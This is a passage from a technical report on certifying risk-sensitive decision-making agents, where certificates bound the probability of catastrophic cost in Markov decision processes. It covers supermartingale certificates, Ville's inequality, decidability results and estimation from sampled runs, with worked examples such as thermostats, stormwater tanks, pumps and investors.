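A defender of the exponential bound might reply that preferring B is not an error, because A's catastrophe is ten times as severe. Taking severity into account has good support. In *Risk-sensitive safety specifications for stochastic systems using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues (2019) object to safety rules that consider only the probability of a violation, because such rules ignore how bad the worst outcomes are. Smith and Chapman point out that an older international standard defined risk as a probability of loss or injury, while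 a more recent one includes both the consequences and their likelihood.

But the double minimisation gives severity a weight that nobody chose. At a given θ, a loss of 100 counts as much as

(exp(100θ) − 1)/(exp(10θ) − 1)

losses of 10. This is 100 at θ = 0.039 and about 50,000 at θ = 0.116, where A's bound is smallest. For B, the bound keeps improving as θ grows, so the weight has no upper limit. The average cost, which counts a loss of 100 as ten losses of 10, favours A.

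A certifier who cares about severity can set separate limits on the probability of reaching a cost of 10 and the probability of reaching 100. Policy A has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching either level, and policy B never reaches 100. The choice between them then depends on limits that other people can see and dispute.

### When more risk aversion makes things worse

Skipping the search over θ and choosing a large value to be safe can fail, and Smith and Chapman's experiments show why. They computed the best exponential-utility policies for two simulated systems over a wide range of θ, then estimated the mean and variance of the cost from ten million runs for each setting. Their values of θ appear below in this report's convention.

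The thermostat controls a heater for an hour, in five-minute steps, and tries to keep a room between 20 and 21 °C. The cost is the sum of the deviations from this range. When the room started at 19.8 or 20 °C, raising θ from almost zero to 30 lowered the variance of the cost but raised its mean, as the "mean plus variance" reading of exponential utility suggests. When the room started at 20.5, 21 or 21.2 °C, this trade-off was negligible and ended at a θ between about 1.25 and 1.5. Larger values of θ led to policies with both a higher mean and a higher variance.

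The other system has two stormwater tanks connected by a pump, and its cost is the volume of water that overflows into a combined sewer during a four-hour storm. When the tanks started with 2 and 5 feet of water, both the mean and variance of the cost rose as θ increased. When they started with 2 and 5.5 feet, there was a trade-off between mean and variance at small θ, but both rose as θ went from 0.5 to 1.

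Comparing the mean and variance of two policies' costs does not prove which one makes catastrophes more common, and Smith and Chapman did not measure exceedance probabilities. Chapman and colleagues had compared the exponential criterion with conditional value-at-risk on similar systems and found that a policy could reduce both the mean and the variance without minimising the average of the worst costs.

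A simpler case shows how choosing a policy at a large fixed θ can raise the exceedance probability. Let L = 8. One policy costs 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, and the other costs 8 or nothing with equal probability. At θ = 2, the second policy has the lower exponential moment because its worst cost is 8 instead of 10, but its mean and variance are much higher and it causes a catastrophe fifty times as often. Minimising the bound over θ as well as over policies avoids this mistake, because the first policy's bound falls to 0.041 at θ ≈ 0.6, while the second's never falls below 0.5.

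Numerical instability also limits how large θ can be. In the stormwater system, Smith and Chapman's calculation became unstable for θ above about 1. For the thermostat, it was stable for θ up to 30 when a temperature inside the desired range counted as a negative cost. The shifted bound needs non-negative costs, however, and after they added a constant to make all costs non-negative, the calculation was stable only up to about 4.

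Smith and Chapman conclude that exponential utility is unlikely to be useful for stormwater management, where regulations refer to physical overflow volumes. They prefer conditional value-at-risk there, but optimising it took 136 hours, compared with 10 minutes for exponential utility, because tracking the accumulated cost made the grid of states 491 times larger. A program that minimised the exceedance probability directly would also have to track the accumulated cost. Smith and Chapman's objection applies mainly to θ as a measure of risk preference. They did not choose θ to suit a particular overflow volume, as the double minimisation would.

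### Very long runs

In the inventory problem, the policy chosen by the bound fails far more often than the optimal policy. Financial mathematicians have proved that, in some models, this disadvantage no longer affects the exponent of the failure probability in the limit of long runs.

Their agent is an investor who wants to avoid a low average growth rate over T years. If the investor starts with a wealth of 1, let C be minus the logarithm of the final wealth, and let the catastrophe level be kT, so that it grows with the length of the run. A catastrophe then means that wealth has grown at an average rate of −k or less. Let Λ(θ) be the long-run growth rate, per year, of the smallest achievable exponential moment. The theorem states that

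(1/T) log min_π P_π(C ≥ kT) → min_θ [Λ(θ) − θk] as T grows.

The left side is the rate at which the smallest possible loss probability shrinks, and the right side is the rate for the double minimisation. The investor can therefore solve an exponential-utility problem at the best θ to get a strategy whose loss probability shrinks at the fastest possible rate.

*Long time asymptotics for optimal investment* (Pham, 2014) gives the conditions: Λ is differentiable at every positive θ, some strategy attains the smallest exponential moment for each θ, the set of allowed strategies is convex, and k is above the slope of Λ at zero, so that a loss is a rare event. The best θ is then where the slope of Λ equals k. If k is above every slope of Λ, the loss probability can be made to fall faster than any exponential.

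Pham's own 2003 theorem, which the survey also restates, concerns the opposite problem of maximising the chance of beating an ambitious target. Hata, Nagai and Sheu (2010), in *Asymptotics of the probability minimizing a "down-side" risk*, proved the result for losses in a market where a few economic factors drive the returns. The factors follow linear equations with normally distributed noise, and the investor may borrow and sell short. The covariance matrix of the asset returns must be positive definite, so that no combination of the risky assets is free of risk. A matrix built from the model's coefficients must also be stable, meaning that all its eigenvalues have negative real parts. *Downside risk minimization via a large deviations approach* (2012) establishes a similar link for an incomplete market, in which investors cannot hedge every risk.

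The result for losses is harder to prove than the one for gains. Showing that no strategy has a better chance of a large gain requires an upper bound on that chance for every strategy, which Markov's inequality supplies. The proof for losses must show that no strategy has a smaller chance of a loss, so it needs a lower bound for every strategy, including those that react to past gains and losses. Markov's inequality gives no lower bounds, so Hata and colleagues had to use more detailed results about the exponential-utility problem.

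They also describe the convexity of Λ as crucial. Pham derives it by noting that an investor can split money between two strategies and so obtain a weighted average of their final wealth. An agent in a general Markov decision process usually cannot average the outcomes of two policies this way. It can toss a coin to choose between them, but each run then follows only one. The theorem therefore does not automatically apply to other decision processes.

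Even where it does apply, it describes rates and not probabilities. Suppose that cash earns no interest and a stock has an expected return of 8 per cent a year and a volatility of 20 per cent. The investor wants to avoid growing by 2 per cent a year or less, so k = −0.02. The exponential-utility investor holds a constant fraction 2/(1 + θ) of wealth in the stock, which gives

Λ(θ) = −0.08·θ/(1 + θ).

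The best θ is 1, so the investor puts all the money in the stock, and the bound is exp(−0.02T). After 100 years the bound is 0.135, while the actual probability of missing the target is 0.023. An investor who maximised average growth would borrow to hold twice as much stock and would miss the target with probability 0.067.

An investor who reacts to past results can do better still. The strategy with the lowest probability of missing the target trades so as to finish with either exactly the target wealth or nothing. By the standard option-pricing calculation, it fails with probability

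1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(exp(−0.02T)) + 0.4√T),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This also shrinks at the rate of exp(−0.02T) in the long run, as the theorem requires. But after 100 years it is only 0.0019, about a twelfth of the probability for the investor who always holds the stock. In those failures, however, the investor loses everything.

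## Certifying an agent whose transition model is known

If a certifier has no reason to trust the software a developer used to choose a policy and a value of θ, the certifier can check a list of numbers, one for each state, against the agent's transition probabilities instead of repeating the search. This check is enough, provided those probabilities are correct.

### One number per state

Fix a memoryless policy and a θ. A certificate is a function W that gives every state a number of at least 1 and satisfies

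W(s) ≥ exp(θc(s,a)) Σ P(s′|s,a) W(s′)

at every state s other than the end state, where a is the action that the policy takes in s. Any such function proves that M(θ) ≤ W(start), and therefore that

P(C ≥ L) ≤ W(start)·exp(−θL).

This is the backward recursion with "equals" relaxed to "is at least". If costs are non-negative, the exact values V form the smallest certificate, but a certificate can use larger values. If the number of steps is limited, the state has to include how many are left.

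Take the agent from the discussion of unbounded runs that stops with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise pays 1 and carries on. It has one state besides the end state, so the condition is

W ≥ 0.1 + 0.9·exp(θ)·W.

At θ = 0.095 the exact exponential moment is 9.702. A developer could submit W = 10 instead. The right-hand side is then 9.997, so the certificate passes. For L = 100 it gives a bound of 7.5 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ from the exact moment.

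The check catches two mistakes that are easy to make when computing M(θ). The first is stopping the recursion too early. Starting from zero, 100 iterations give 6.26, which is too low because the sum still omits longer runs. With W = 6.26 the right-hand side is 6.30, so the certificate fails. The second is solving the linear equations beyond the breakdown point. For this agent the solution is then negative, so it fails the requirement that a certificate be at least 1.

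Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* that the sign of the solution is always enough to detect the second mistake. They study Markov chains in which each step multiplies a running product by a positive factor, such as exp(θc). If every run ends and the start state can reach every other state, the equations have a non-negative solution only when the expected product is finite. That solution is unique and equals the expected product. A program that finds a non-negative solution therefore does not also need to compute the spectral radius.

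### Why the inequality is enough

Let C_t be the cost incurred in the first t steps, s_t the state after them, and

Z_t = exp(θC_t)·W(s_t).

Given the run so far, the expected value of Z at the next step is

exp(θC_t)·exp(θc(s_t,a)) Σ P(s′|s_t,a) W(s′),

and the certificate's inequality says that this is at most Z_t. A sequence whose expected next value never exceeds its current value is called a supermartingale. The gambler's fortune in an unfavourable game is the usual example.

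The average of Z_t never increases with t, so it is always at most its initial value, W(start). Once a run has ended, Z_t stays at exp(θC)·W(end), which is at least exp(θC). Since Z_t is never negative, the average of its limit is at most the lower limit of its averages, by Fatou's lemma. Hence M(θ) ≤ W(start).

If costs are non-negative, the proof holds even if some runs never end. W is at least 1, so the average of exp(θC_t) is at most W(start) for every t. Since C_t rises towards C, the same bound holds for the average of exp(θC).

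### Costs that can be negative

Some agents recover part of what they use. Suppose a robot starts with 10 units of charge in a large battery, and each step drains 1 unit with probability 0.4 or adds 1 with probability 0.6. Drain counts as cost, and charging as negative cost. The robot stops permanently if the net drain ever reaches 10, even if the remaining steps would have brought it back below 10.

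A bound on the probability of a high final cost can be too low to bound the probability that the cost reaches that level at some point during the run. Over 100 steps, the net drain ends at 10 or more with probability 0.0017, and the Chernoff bound on that probability is 0.0104. The drain reaches 10 at some point with probability 0.016, which exceeds the bound.

Ville's inequality covers the whole run. For a non-negative supermartingale and any a > 0,

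P(Z_t ≥ a for some t) ≤ E[Z_0]/a.

To prove it, we freeze Z when it first reaches a. The frozen sequence is still a supermartingale, so its average after n steps is at most E[Z_0]. The runs that have reached a by then contribute at least a times their probability to this average. Dividing by a and letting n grow gives the result.

Since W ≥ 1 in every state, Z_t is at least exp(θL) whenever C_t is at least L. So the probability that the running cost ever reaches L is at most W(start)·exp(−θL). A bound on the final cost needs W ≥ 1 only at the end state, and W ≥ 0 elsewhere. The battery's Chernoff bound uses a θ of about 0.30. At that θ, each remaining step multiplies the expected exponential by 0.985, so the exact values lie below 1 and the bound fails for the running cost.

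At θ = log 1.5, the average of exp(θc) over one step is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6/1.5 = 1. The constant function W = 1 is then a certificate, so the probability of running flat is at most 1.5⁻¹⁰, or about 0.017, in a run of any length. In an endless run, the probability is exactly 1.5⁻¹⁰.

An operator can also use Z_t while the agent is running. After t steps, W(s_t)·exp(−θ(L − C_t)) bounds the probability of a catastrophe from that point on. For the 100-step agent with θ = log 11, this bound starts at 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ and rises to 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ by step 50 if the agent has incurred a cost of 5 by then. If the operator halts the agent when the bound reaches 0.001, the probability of a halt is at most 0.053 per cent, by Ville's inequality.

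### Certifying every policy at once

If the inequality holds for every action available in each state, the same proof bounds M(θ) for every policy, including policies that randomise or remember past costs. The certifier therefore does not need to know how the agent chooses its actions.

Suppose an agent with 100 steps can choose at each step between a 1 per cent chance of paying 1 and a 0.4 per cent chance of paying 2. At θ = 1.3, the average of exp(θc) is 1.027 for the first action and 1.0499 for the second. So 1.05ⁿ is a certificate, where n is the number of steps left. For L = 10 it gives

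1.05¹⁰⁰·exp(−13) ≈ 3.0 × 10⁻⁴.

No policy can cause a catastrophe with probability above this bound, even one designed to do so. An agent that always takes the second action causes one with probability 5.6 × 10⁻⁵, so the bound is at most about five times the worst-case probability. Computing the worst case exactly is the kind of problem that Haase and Kiefer showed to be PSPACE-hard in general.

For a fixed θ, the smallest certificate of this kind solves a linear program, because every inequality is linear in W. Baier and colleagues (2025) show that if every policy eventually ends the run and all factors are rational, an algorithm can find the largest expected product in polynomial time. Some deterministic, memoryless policy attains this maximum.

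A developer who wants the best policy, rather than a guarantee about the worst, must minimise the expected product. The same paper includes an incorrect remark that this can be done by replacing every factor with its reciprocal, maximising, and inverting the result. This fails because the average of reciprocals is not generally the reciprocal of the average. At the robot's junction with θ = 0.5, the smallest achievable value is 4.48, by the main road. The reciprocal method selects the mountain pass and gives 3.05, which neither road achieves. In effect, it replaces exp(θC) with exp(−θC), which favours risky policies. The paper's theorems about maximisation do not depend on the remark.

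A certifier doesn't need the shortcut either. If at least one action in each state satisfies the inequality, the developer can submit W with those actions, and W certifies the policy that takes them.

### Rounding upwards

Exponentials of non-zero rational numbers are irrational, so a computer can only approximate exp(θc). If it rounds a factor down, a function that narrowly fails the inequality may appear to pass, and the result is no longer a proof. A checker therefore has to round up at every operation on the right-hand side and when computing exp(−θL).

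Stopping the usual series for eˣ, 1 + x + x²/2 + …, early always gives too small a number when x is positive, because all the terms are positive. *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers* (Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti, 2026) gives an explicit limit on the error. If x lies between −k and k for some k ≥ 1, stopping at the power N + 8k² or later leaves an error of at most 2⁻ᴺ, so adding 2⁻ᴺ to the partial sum gives a safe upper value. The limit is conservative, since for x = 1 and N = 40 it requires going up to the 48th power, when the 14th is enough.

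When costs are whole numbers, the certifier can avoid irrational numbers by choosing θ so that exp(θ) is a rational number b. Every factor is then a power of b. For the 100-step agent with θ = log 11, each step contributes exactly 0.99 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1, and the bound is exactly 1.1¹⁰⁰/11¹⁰. This is impractical for very large costs, since 11 to the power of a million has more than a million digits, and rounding up is then better.

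The developer's solver also makes small errors, so a W computed as an exact solution may fail a strict check. To leave some room, the developer can multiply every factor by 1 + η before solving, where η is, say, one in a billion. This is equivalent to adding a tiny cost to every step. For an agent with 100 steps, the relative increase in W is at most about 100η. For the agent that stops with probability 0.1, the relative increase is about 96η at θ = 0.095 and grows without limit as θ approaches the breakdown point.

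### Comparing with a threshold exactly

Rounding up is enough to get an upper bound, but a regulation might require the entropic risk to be at most some exact number t. If the true value is extremely close to t, it may be unclear in advance how many digits a program must compute to check this. Computing enough digits will distinguish the value from t if they differ, but cannot prove that they are equal.

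Baier and colleagues studied this comparison in 2023 for decision processes and for games in which an opponent makes some of the choices. They needed Schanuel's conjecture when the base of the exponential is e. They did not need it for rational bases, because every number in the calculation is then algebraic (a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients). In the extended version of a 2025 conference paper, Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti removed the need for the conjecture for base e when the probabilities, rewards and threshold are rational and the risk parameter is a fixed algebraic number.

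Their method relies on what they call a root barrier. Evaluating a polynomial with integer coefficients at a number such as e gives either zero or a value at least a certain distance from zero. The barrier is that distance, calculated from the polynomial's degree and the size of its coefficients. A program that computes the value more precisely than the barrier can therefore decide whether it is positive, negative or zero.

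| Inputs | Decision processes | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Base e, general inputs | decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds | decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds |
| Base e, rational model, fixed algebraic risk parameter | exponential time | exponential time |
| Rational base and rational inputs | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Rational base, small whole-number rewards, simple fractions for the risk parameter and threshold | polynomial time | NP and coNP |

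A problem in both NP and coNP has easily checked proofs for "yes" answers and for "no" answers.

These results are for non-negative rewards with a negative exponent, and not all of them carry over to costs. In the 2023 paper, Baier and colleagues treat exp(−γr) as the probability that a run continues after collecting a reward of r. The expected exponential is then the probability that the run survives until the rewards stop. A cost of c instead contributes a factor of exp(θc), which is more than 1 and so cannot be a probability.

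For a run of exactly n steps there is a way round this. If no step costs more than c_max, treat the saving c_max − c as a reward. With R as the total of these savings,

exp(θC) = exp(θn·c_max)·exp(−θR).

The first factor is a constant, and the second has the form the theorems cover. The model then needs a copy of each state for each step, and shorter runs can be padded with zero-cost steps.

Runs of unlimited length have no such constant. The 2025 paper on multiplicative rewards allows factors above 1 for these runs, but its algorithms require the factors to be rational. A certifier can round irrational factors up to rational ones and obtain a valid bound, as long as the rounded factors still give a finite value.

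### Agents that cannot see the whole state

Many agents act on partial information, and the standard model for them is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which observations may not reveal the state. The agent's controller may keep some memory of past observations. If that memory can take only finitely many values, the hidden state and the memory together form an ordinary Markov chain, because they determine the probabilities of the next state and memory. The recursion and the certificate then use these pairs in place of states. This works even though the agent does not know the hidden state, because the certifier's model includes it.

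An agent looks after a pump for 100 steps. A healthy pump costs nothing and becomes worn with probability 0.01 at each step. A worn pump costs 1 per step and sets off an alarm with probability 1/2 at each step. The agent observes the alarms but not the wear. To avoid needless work, it waits for a second alarm before replacing the pump, so its memory holds the number of alarms since the last replacement, 0 or 1.

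Only three pairs occur. Choose θ so that exp(θ) = 1.62, and let n be the number of steps left.

| Pump | Alarms remembered | W with n steps left | Right-hand side of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 1.08ⁿ | (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 9)·1.08ⁿ⁻¹ |
| Worn | 0 | 9 × 1.08ⁿ | 1.62·(0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 3)·1.08ⁿ⁻¹ |
| Worn | 1 | 3 × 1.08ⁿ | 1.62·(0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1)·1.08ⁿ⁻¹ |

The two sides are equal in every row, so the certificate passes without rounding. If a total cost of 40 is a catastrophe and the pump starts healthy, the probability of catastrophe is at most 1.08¹⁰⁰/1.62⁴⁰, or about 9.2 × 10⁻⁶.

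The number of pairs of model state and memory value grows quickly with the size of the agent's memory. An agent that remembers its last three observations, each with ten possible values, has 1,000 possible memory values. In a model with 10,000 states, that makes ten million pairs. A neural network with a large internal memory has far too many pairs to list.

Finding the best controller is much harder than checking a given one. With full observation, a controller needs only the current state to optimize the exponential criterion, but with partial information it may have to use everything it has seen. Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, prove that for a fixed number of steps, deciding whether some controller achieves a given entropic risk is PSPACE-hard but decidable. The result covers costs because rewards may have either sign. Their decidability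 proof for base e does not need Schanuel's conjecture, because with a rational risk parameter every exponential is a power of a single transcendental number. The exact complexity of the fixed-length problem remains open.

The hardness proof starts from an older result: it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether some controller can avoid a set of bad steps with certainty. Translated into costs, the agent pays v at the last step if it has failed to avoid them. If it succeeds with probability p, the entropic risk is

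(1/θ) log(p + (1 − p)·exp(θv)),

which is zero only when p = 1. A program that could tell whether some controller has zero entropic risk would therefore solve the older problem too.

When runs have no length limit, the question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Latha and colleagues use a known method to turn a simple computer program into a decision process with a single observation, so the agent learns nothing as it goes. If the program halts, some controller reaches a target state with probability above b. If it runs forever, no controller reaches the target with probability above a smaller number a. An agent that receives a reward at the target therefore has a clearly higher best value when the program halts. Because of this gap, even a close approximation of the best value would reveal whether the program halts, which no algorithm can decide in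 general.

The theorem is about maximising non-negative rewards. If the rewards are treated as costs, the same construction shows that no algorithm can decide whether every controller keeps the exponential moment below a given level. If costs can be negative, the construction also works for the task of finding a controller with a low exponential moment. It then adds a cost of v at the start and subtracts v at the target.

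Sufficient conditions are still available. A certificate that holds for every action in every hidden state covers all controllers, because an agent with full information can do anything that an agent with less information can. However, the resulting bound may be too loose to be useful. An agent that never replaces the pump reaches a cost of 40 in 45 per cent of runs, so any bound on the probability of reaching that cost must be at least 45 per cent if it covers every controller.

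### When to compute the probability exactly

Tracking the accumulated cost gives the exact exceedance probability and takes little computation when costs are small whole numbers. With 10,000 states and L = 10, there are only 100,000 pairs of state and accumulated cost, so the exponential bound is unnecessary.

The two methods are closely related. Let U(s,y) be a non-negative function of the state s and the cost y so far, with U(s,y) ≥ 1 whenever y ≥ L and

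U(s,y) ≥ Σ P(s′|s,a) U(s′, y + c(s,a)).

Every such function bounds the probability of catastrophe, and for non-negative costs the smallest one is the exact probability. The exponential certificate is the case U(s,y) = W(s)·exp(θ(y − L)). It fixes in advance how the bound depends on y, so it needs one number per state instead of one per pair (s,y).

That saving matters in cases like the earlier example, where a company counts costs in cents and sets its catastrophe level at 100,000 dollars. With 10,000 states, the exact method has 100 billion pairs. If costs are real-valued, the number of possible totals can multiply at every step and may become too large to list.

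Before using the exponential bound in such a case, a certifier should try a coarser grid. Rounding each step's cost up to the next multiple of 10 dollars leaves 100 million pairs of state and accumulated cost. Over 1,000 steps, the rounding adds less than 10,000 dollars to the total, so the computed figure lies between the probability of reaching 100,000 dollars and the probability of reaching 90,000. If each state has ten possible successors, the calculation takes about 10¹² operations, compared with 10⁸ for the exponential bound at one θ. The grid is feasible here and may well give a tighter bound, particularly for rare large losses. The exponential bound is the practical choice when the model has many more states or the certifier has to try many designs.

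### Controllers and learned policies

Physical controllers usually have continuous states, so a certificate has to be a formula instead of a list of values. Suppose a vehicle's deviation x from its path is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, and normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1 is then added. A failure is a deviation of 15 or more, in either direction, at any of 100 steps. If the cost of each step is the increase in x², the accumulated cost is the current x² minus its starting value. These costs can be negative, so the appropriate bound is Ville's inequality.

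Take W(x) = exp(0.083x²), which already includes the accumulated cost. By the formula for the exponential of a squared normal variable,

E[W(next x)] = 1.095·exp(0.0806x²).

When x is large this is below W(x), and when x is small it exceeds W(x) by at most 0.252. So W plus 0.252 times the number of steps left is a non-negative supermartingale. If the vehicle starts on its path, Ville's inequality bounds the probability of failure by

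(1 + 100 × 0.252)/exp(0.083 × 15²) ≈ 2.0 × 10⁻⁷.

A better method exists for this simple controller. The deviation at each step is normally distributed, and adding the failure probabilities for the 100 steps gives at most about 6 × 10⁻⁹. The certificate is more useful for non-linear systems, where the distribution of the deviation rarely has a simple formula. Steinhardt and Tedrake (2012), in *Finite-time regional verification of stochastic non-linear systems*, search for exponential functions of this kind by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, use Freedman's inequality, an exponential bound for processes whose random steps have limited size and variance.

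A learned policy without memory can be certified like any other fixed policy, but its formula may be a neural network with thousands of parameters. A program can test the inequality at only finitely many points, so to cover the gaps it needs a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast each side can change. This is difficult because exponentials can be very steep. In the vehicle example, W has a slope of about 3 × 10⁸ at x = 15, so the test points would have to be extremely close together, whereas the slope of log W there is only 2.5. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a network to represent the logarithm of the certificate.

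## When the model is estimated from data or wrong

The certificates in the previous section are only as reliable as the transition probabilities used to compute them. A certifier may have only records of test runs, or a model fitted to such records.

### Averaging over test runs

Given the costs C₁, …, C_N of N independent runs, the obvious estimate of the exponential moment is

M̂(θ) = (1/N) Σ exp(θCᵢ).

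The average of exp(θ × cost) over N independent runs is an unbiased estimate of M(θ). Its variance is (M(2θ) − M(θ)²)/N, so its accuracy at θ depends on the moment at 2θ. For the 100-step agent, M(1) is 5.49 and M(2) is about 489, so an estimate of M(1) from 10,000 runs has a standard error of 4 per cent. At θ = log 11, where the bound is smallest, the same percentage error would require more than 10²⁸ runs.

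The variance can be infinite even when M(θ) is finite. For the agent that stops with probability 0.1 at each step, the best θ for L = 100 is 0.095, and the variance is infinite because 2θ = 0.19 is far beyond the breakdown point of 0.105. Moharrami and colleagues cap their exponentials partly because the sampling noise can have infinite variance even if their algorithm starts from the exact answer.

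But variance exaggerates the difficulty, because a few extremely rare runs can dominate it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the number of runs needed is roughly exp(D(P_θ‖P)), where D(P_θ‖P) is the relative entropy of the tilted distribution P_θ with respect to the true distribution P. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that this quantity can be finite even when the mean squared error is infinite.

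At the best θ, that relative entropy is minus the logarithm of the Chernoff bound, so the number of runs needed to estimate the bound is about one divided by the bound, or 1.9 million for the 100-step agent. This is only an order of magnitude. A sample of that size typically gives an estimate of about half of M(θ) or less, because 55 per cent of M(θ) comes from catastrophes, the runs that cost 10 or more, which occur once in 13 million runs.

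### When the sample misses the loss

For the earlier agent, which costs 100 with probability one in a million and otherwise costs nothing, 100,000 test runs have about a 90 per cent chance of not including the loss. In that case every recorded cost is zero and M̂(θ) equals 1 for every θ. With L = 10 and θ = 2, the computed bound is exp(−20), or 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is about 500 times smaller than the true probability. The shifted bound is zero. The standard error calculated from the sample is also zero, so it does not indicate that the sample has missed the loss.

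Searching for the best θ makes this worse. *Convergence of large deviation estimators* (Rohwer, Angeletti and Touchette, 2014) describes how the highest-cost run in the sample dominates the sum as θ grows. If that run's cost is below L, the estimated bound falls toward zero as θ grows, whatever the agent's true risk. Suppose the highest cost in 1,000 runs of the 100-step agent is 5. At θ = 5 the estimated bound is then at most exp(−25), or 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, while the true probability is 7.6 × 10⁻⁸.

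For many unbounded costs, Rohwer and colleagues find a critical θ beyond which the estimate is unreliable, and ordinary error bars are valid only up to half that value. If the cost is normally distributed, the critical value grows like the square root of log N, where N is the number of runs, so squaring N raises it by only 41 per cent. They regard bounded costs as easier, since a large enough sample covers the whole range. For the loss of 100, which is also bounded, such a sample requires several million runs.

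Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, for any tolerance, the estimated variance falls below it with high probability at some sample size that depends only on the tolerance, not on how hard the problem is. A small estimated variance therefore does not show that the estimate is accurate. They suggest checking what share of the sum comes from its largest term. In a million runs of the 100-step agent at θ = log 11, a single run that costs 9 would typically supply about a third of the sum, which is a clear warning. They also give an example in which this check fails. The missing loss is a similar case, because all the terms are equal and none stands out.

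Converting M̂(θ) into entropic risk takes a logarithm, which is concave, so the estimated risk is too low on average even though M̂(θ) is not. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (Sadana, Delage and Georghiou, 2024) simulates an insurer that sets its premium from the estimated risk. With the most risk-averse settings, the estimates were still markedly too low at 500 recorded losses.

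Their correction fits a distribution to the data, draws new samples from it, measures how far the estimate typically falls short in those samples, and adds the difference. An ordinary maximum-likelihood fit left much of the bias, so they fit the distribution to the extremes of the data, or to the spread of estimated risk across batches. The corrected estimate converges to the truth as the data grow, but it is not an upper limit for any given sample size. The correction also has nothing to extrapolate from when all 100,000 recorded costs are zero.

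### Limits that hold with stated confidence

A certifier needs an upper limit that is wrong in, say, at most 5 per cent of tests. Hoeffding's inequality supplies one for the average of any bounded quantity. Counting every cost above L as L, let

Y = (exp(θ·min(C, L)) − 1)/(exp(θL) − 1).

Y lies between 0 and 1, and its mean is the shifted bound for non-negative costs. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95 per cent confidence the mean of Y is at most

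(average of Y in the sample) + √(log 20/(2N)).

With a million runs, the added term is 0.0012 for every θ. So this method cannot certify that the probability is below about one in 800, even if every run has zero cost. Without the cap at L, the exponential would have a wider range and the limit would be worse.

Counting failures gives a limit about 400 times lower at the same confidence if a million runs produce none. If an agent fails with probability p on each run, the probability of no failures in a million runs is (1 − p)^1,000,000, which drops to 5 per cent at p = 3.0 × 10⁻⁶. Observing no failures therefore gives 95 per cent confidence that p is at most 3.0 × 10⁻⁶.

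Hoeffding's inequality is crude, and inequalities that use the sample variance would close most of this gap. But no method that works for every agent can do much better than counting catastrophes. Any agent can be altered to add a one-in-a-million chance of sudden catastrophe to each run. In 37 per cent of million-run tests, the added catastrophe never happens and the records look exactly like the original agent's. A method that put the original agent's probability of catastrophe below one in a million would therefore be wrong about the altered agent in those tests. Exponential moments thus add little to black-box testing, where the certifier sees only the total cost of each run.

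### What knowledge of the structure adds

A certifier who knows how the total cost arises can get a much tighter bound from the same runs. Suppose the 100-step agent's steps are known to be independent and equally risky. Then 10,000 runs contain a million observations of a single step. If 10,000 of those steps cost 1, the 95 per cent upper limit on the step probability is about 0.01016, and the Chernoff bound at that value is 6.2 × 10⁻⁷. Counting catastrophes in the same runs could certify no bound lower than 3 × 10⁻⁴.

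The result depends entirely on the assumption of independence. A certifier who pooled the steps without tracking which run each came from would also pass the agent with block failures, even though that agent causes a catastrophe in one run in ten.

Structure also helps if the certifier can change the probabilities in a simulator. Importance sampling runs the tilted agent, whose steps cost 1 with probability 0.1, and gives each catastrophe the weight M(θ)exp(−θC) to undo the tilt. At θ = log 11, 10,000 tilted runs estimate the true probability of catastrophe with a standard error of 2.3 per cent. Ordinary simulation would need about 24 billion runs for the same precision. However, the weights are correct only if the simulator's original probabilities are correct.

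### How many runs it takes to learn a policy

Learning a good policy from data brings in the same exponential. Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, study a learner that observes whole runs and must find a policy whose entropic risk is within ε of the best. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and a cost c corresponds to a reward of 1 − c. With G as the largest total reward a run can earn, they prove that in the worst case the number of runs grows like

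exp(θG)/ε²,

multiplied by the numbers of states, actions and steps. Their algorithm matches this up to logarithmic factors when ε is small. Earlier methods needed exp(2θH), where H is the number of steps, so the saving is considerable: at θ = 1 and G = H = 10, the exponential factor falls from 490 million to 22,000.

In the risk-averse version of the hard example, one action at one step slightly changes the chance of a disaster whose probability is about exp(−θH). The disaster is just common enough for its exponential weight to matter, so the learner has to sample it many times.

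Even with a simulator that can start from any state, the number of samples needed still grows exponentially in θ/(1 − β), where β is the discount factor. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* showed this for the criterion that applies entropic risk afresh at every step. Its lower bound contains the factor exp(θ/(1 − β)), and its upper bound contains the square of that factor. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the same algorithm more carefully and removed the square. The two bounds still differ by a power of 1/(1 − β).

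Ghosh and Moharrami (2025), in *Online Learning in Risk Sensitive constrained MDP*, ask for something closer to certification: the agent must respect a limit on entropic risk while it learns. They prove that the average violation per run shrinks to zero, at a rate of at most

((exp(θH) − 1)/θ) · K^(−1/4)

over K runs, times further factors. With θ = 1 and H = 10, even without those factors, the guarantee drops below one unit only after 2 × 10¹⁷ runs. The actual violations may be much smaller, since this is an upper limit. But the average also lets a run that is safer than required make up for one that is not, which is little comfort where a single catastrophe matters.

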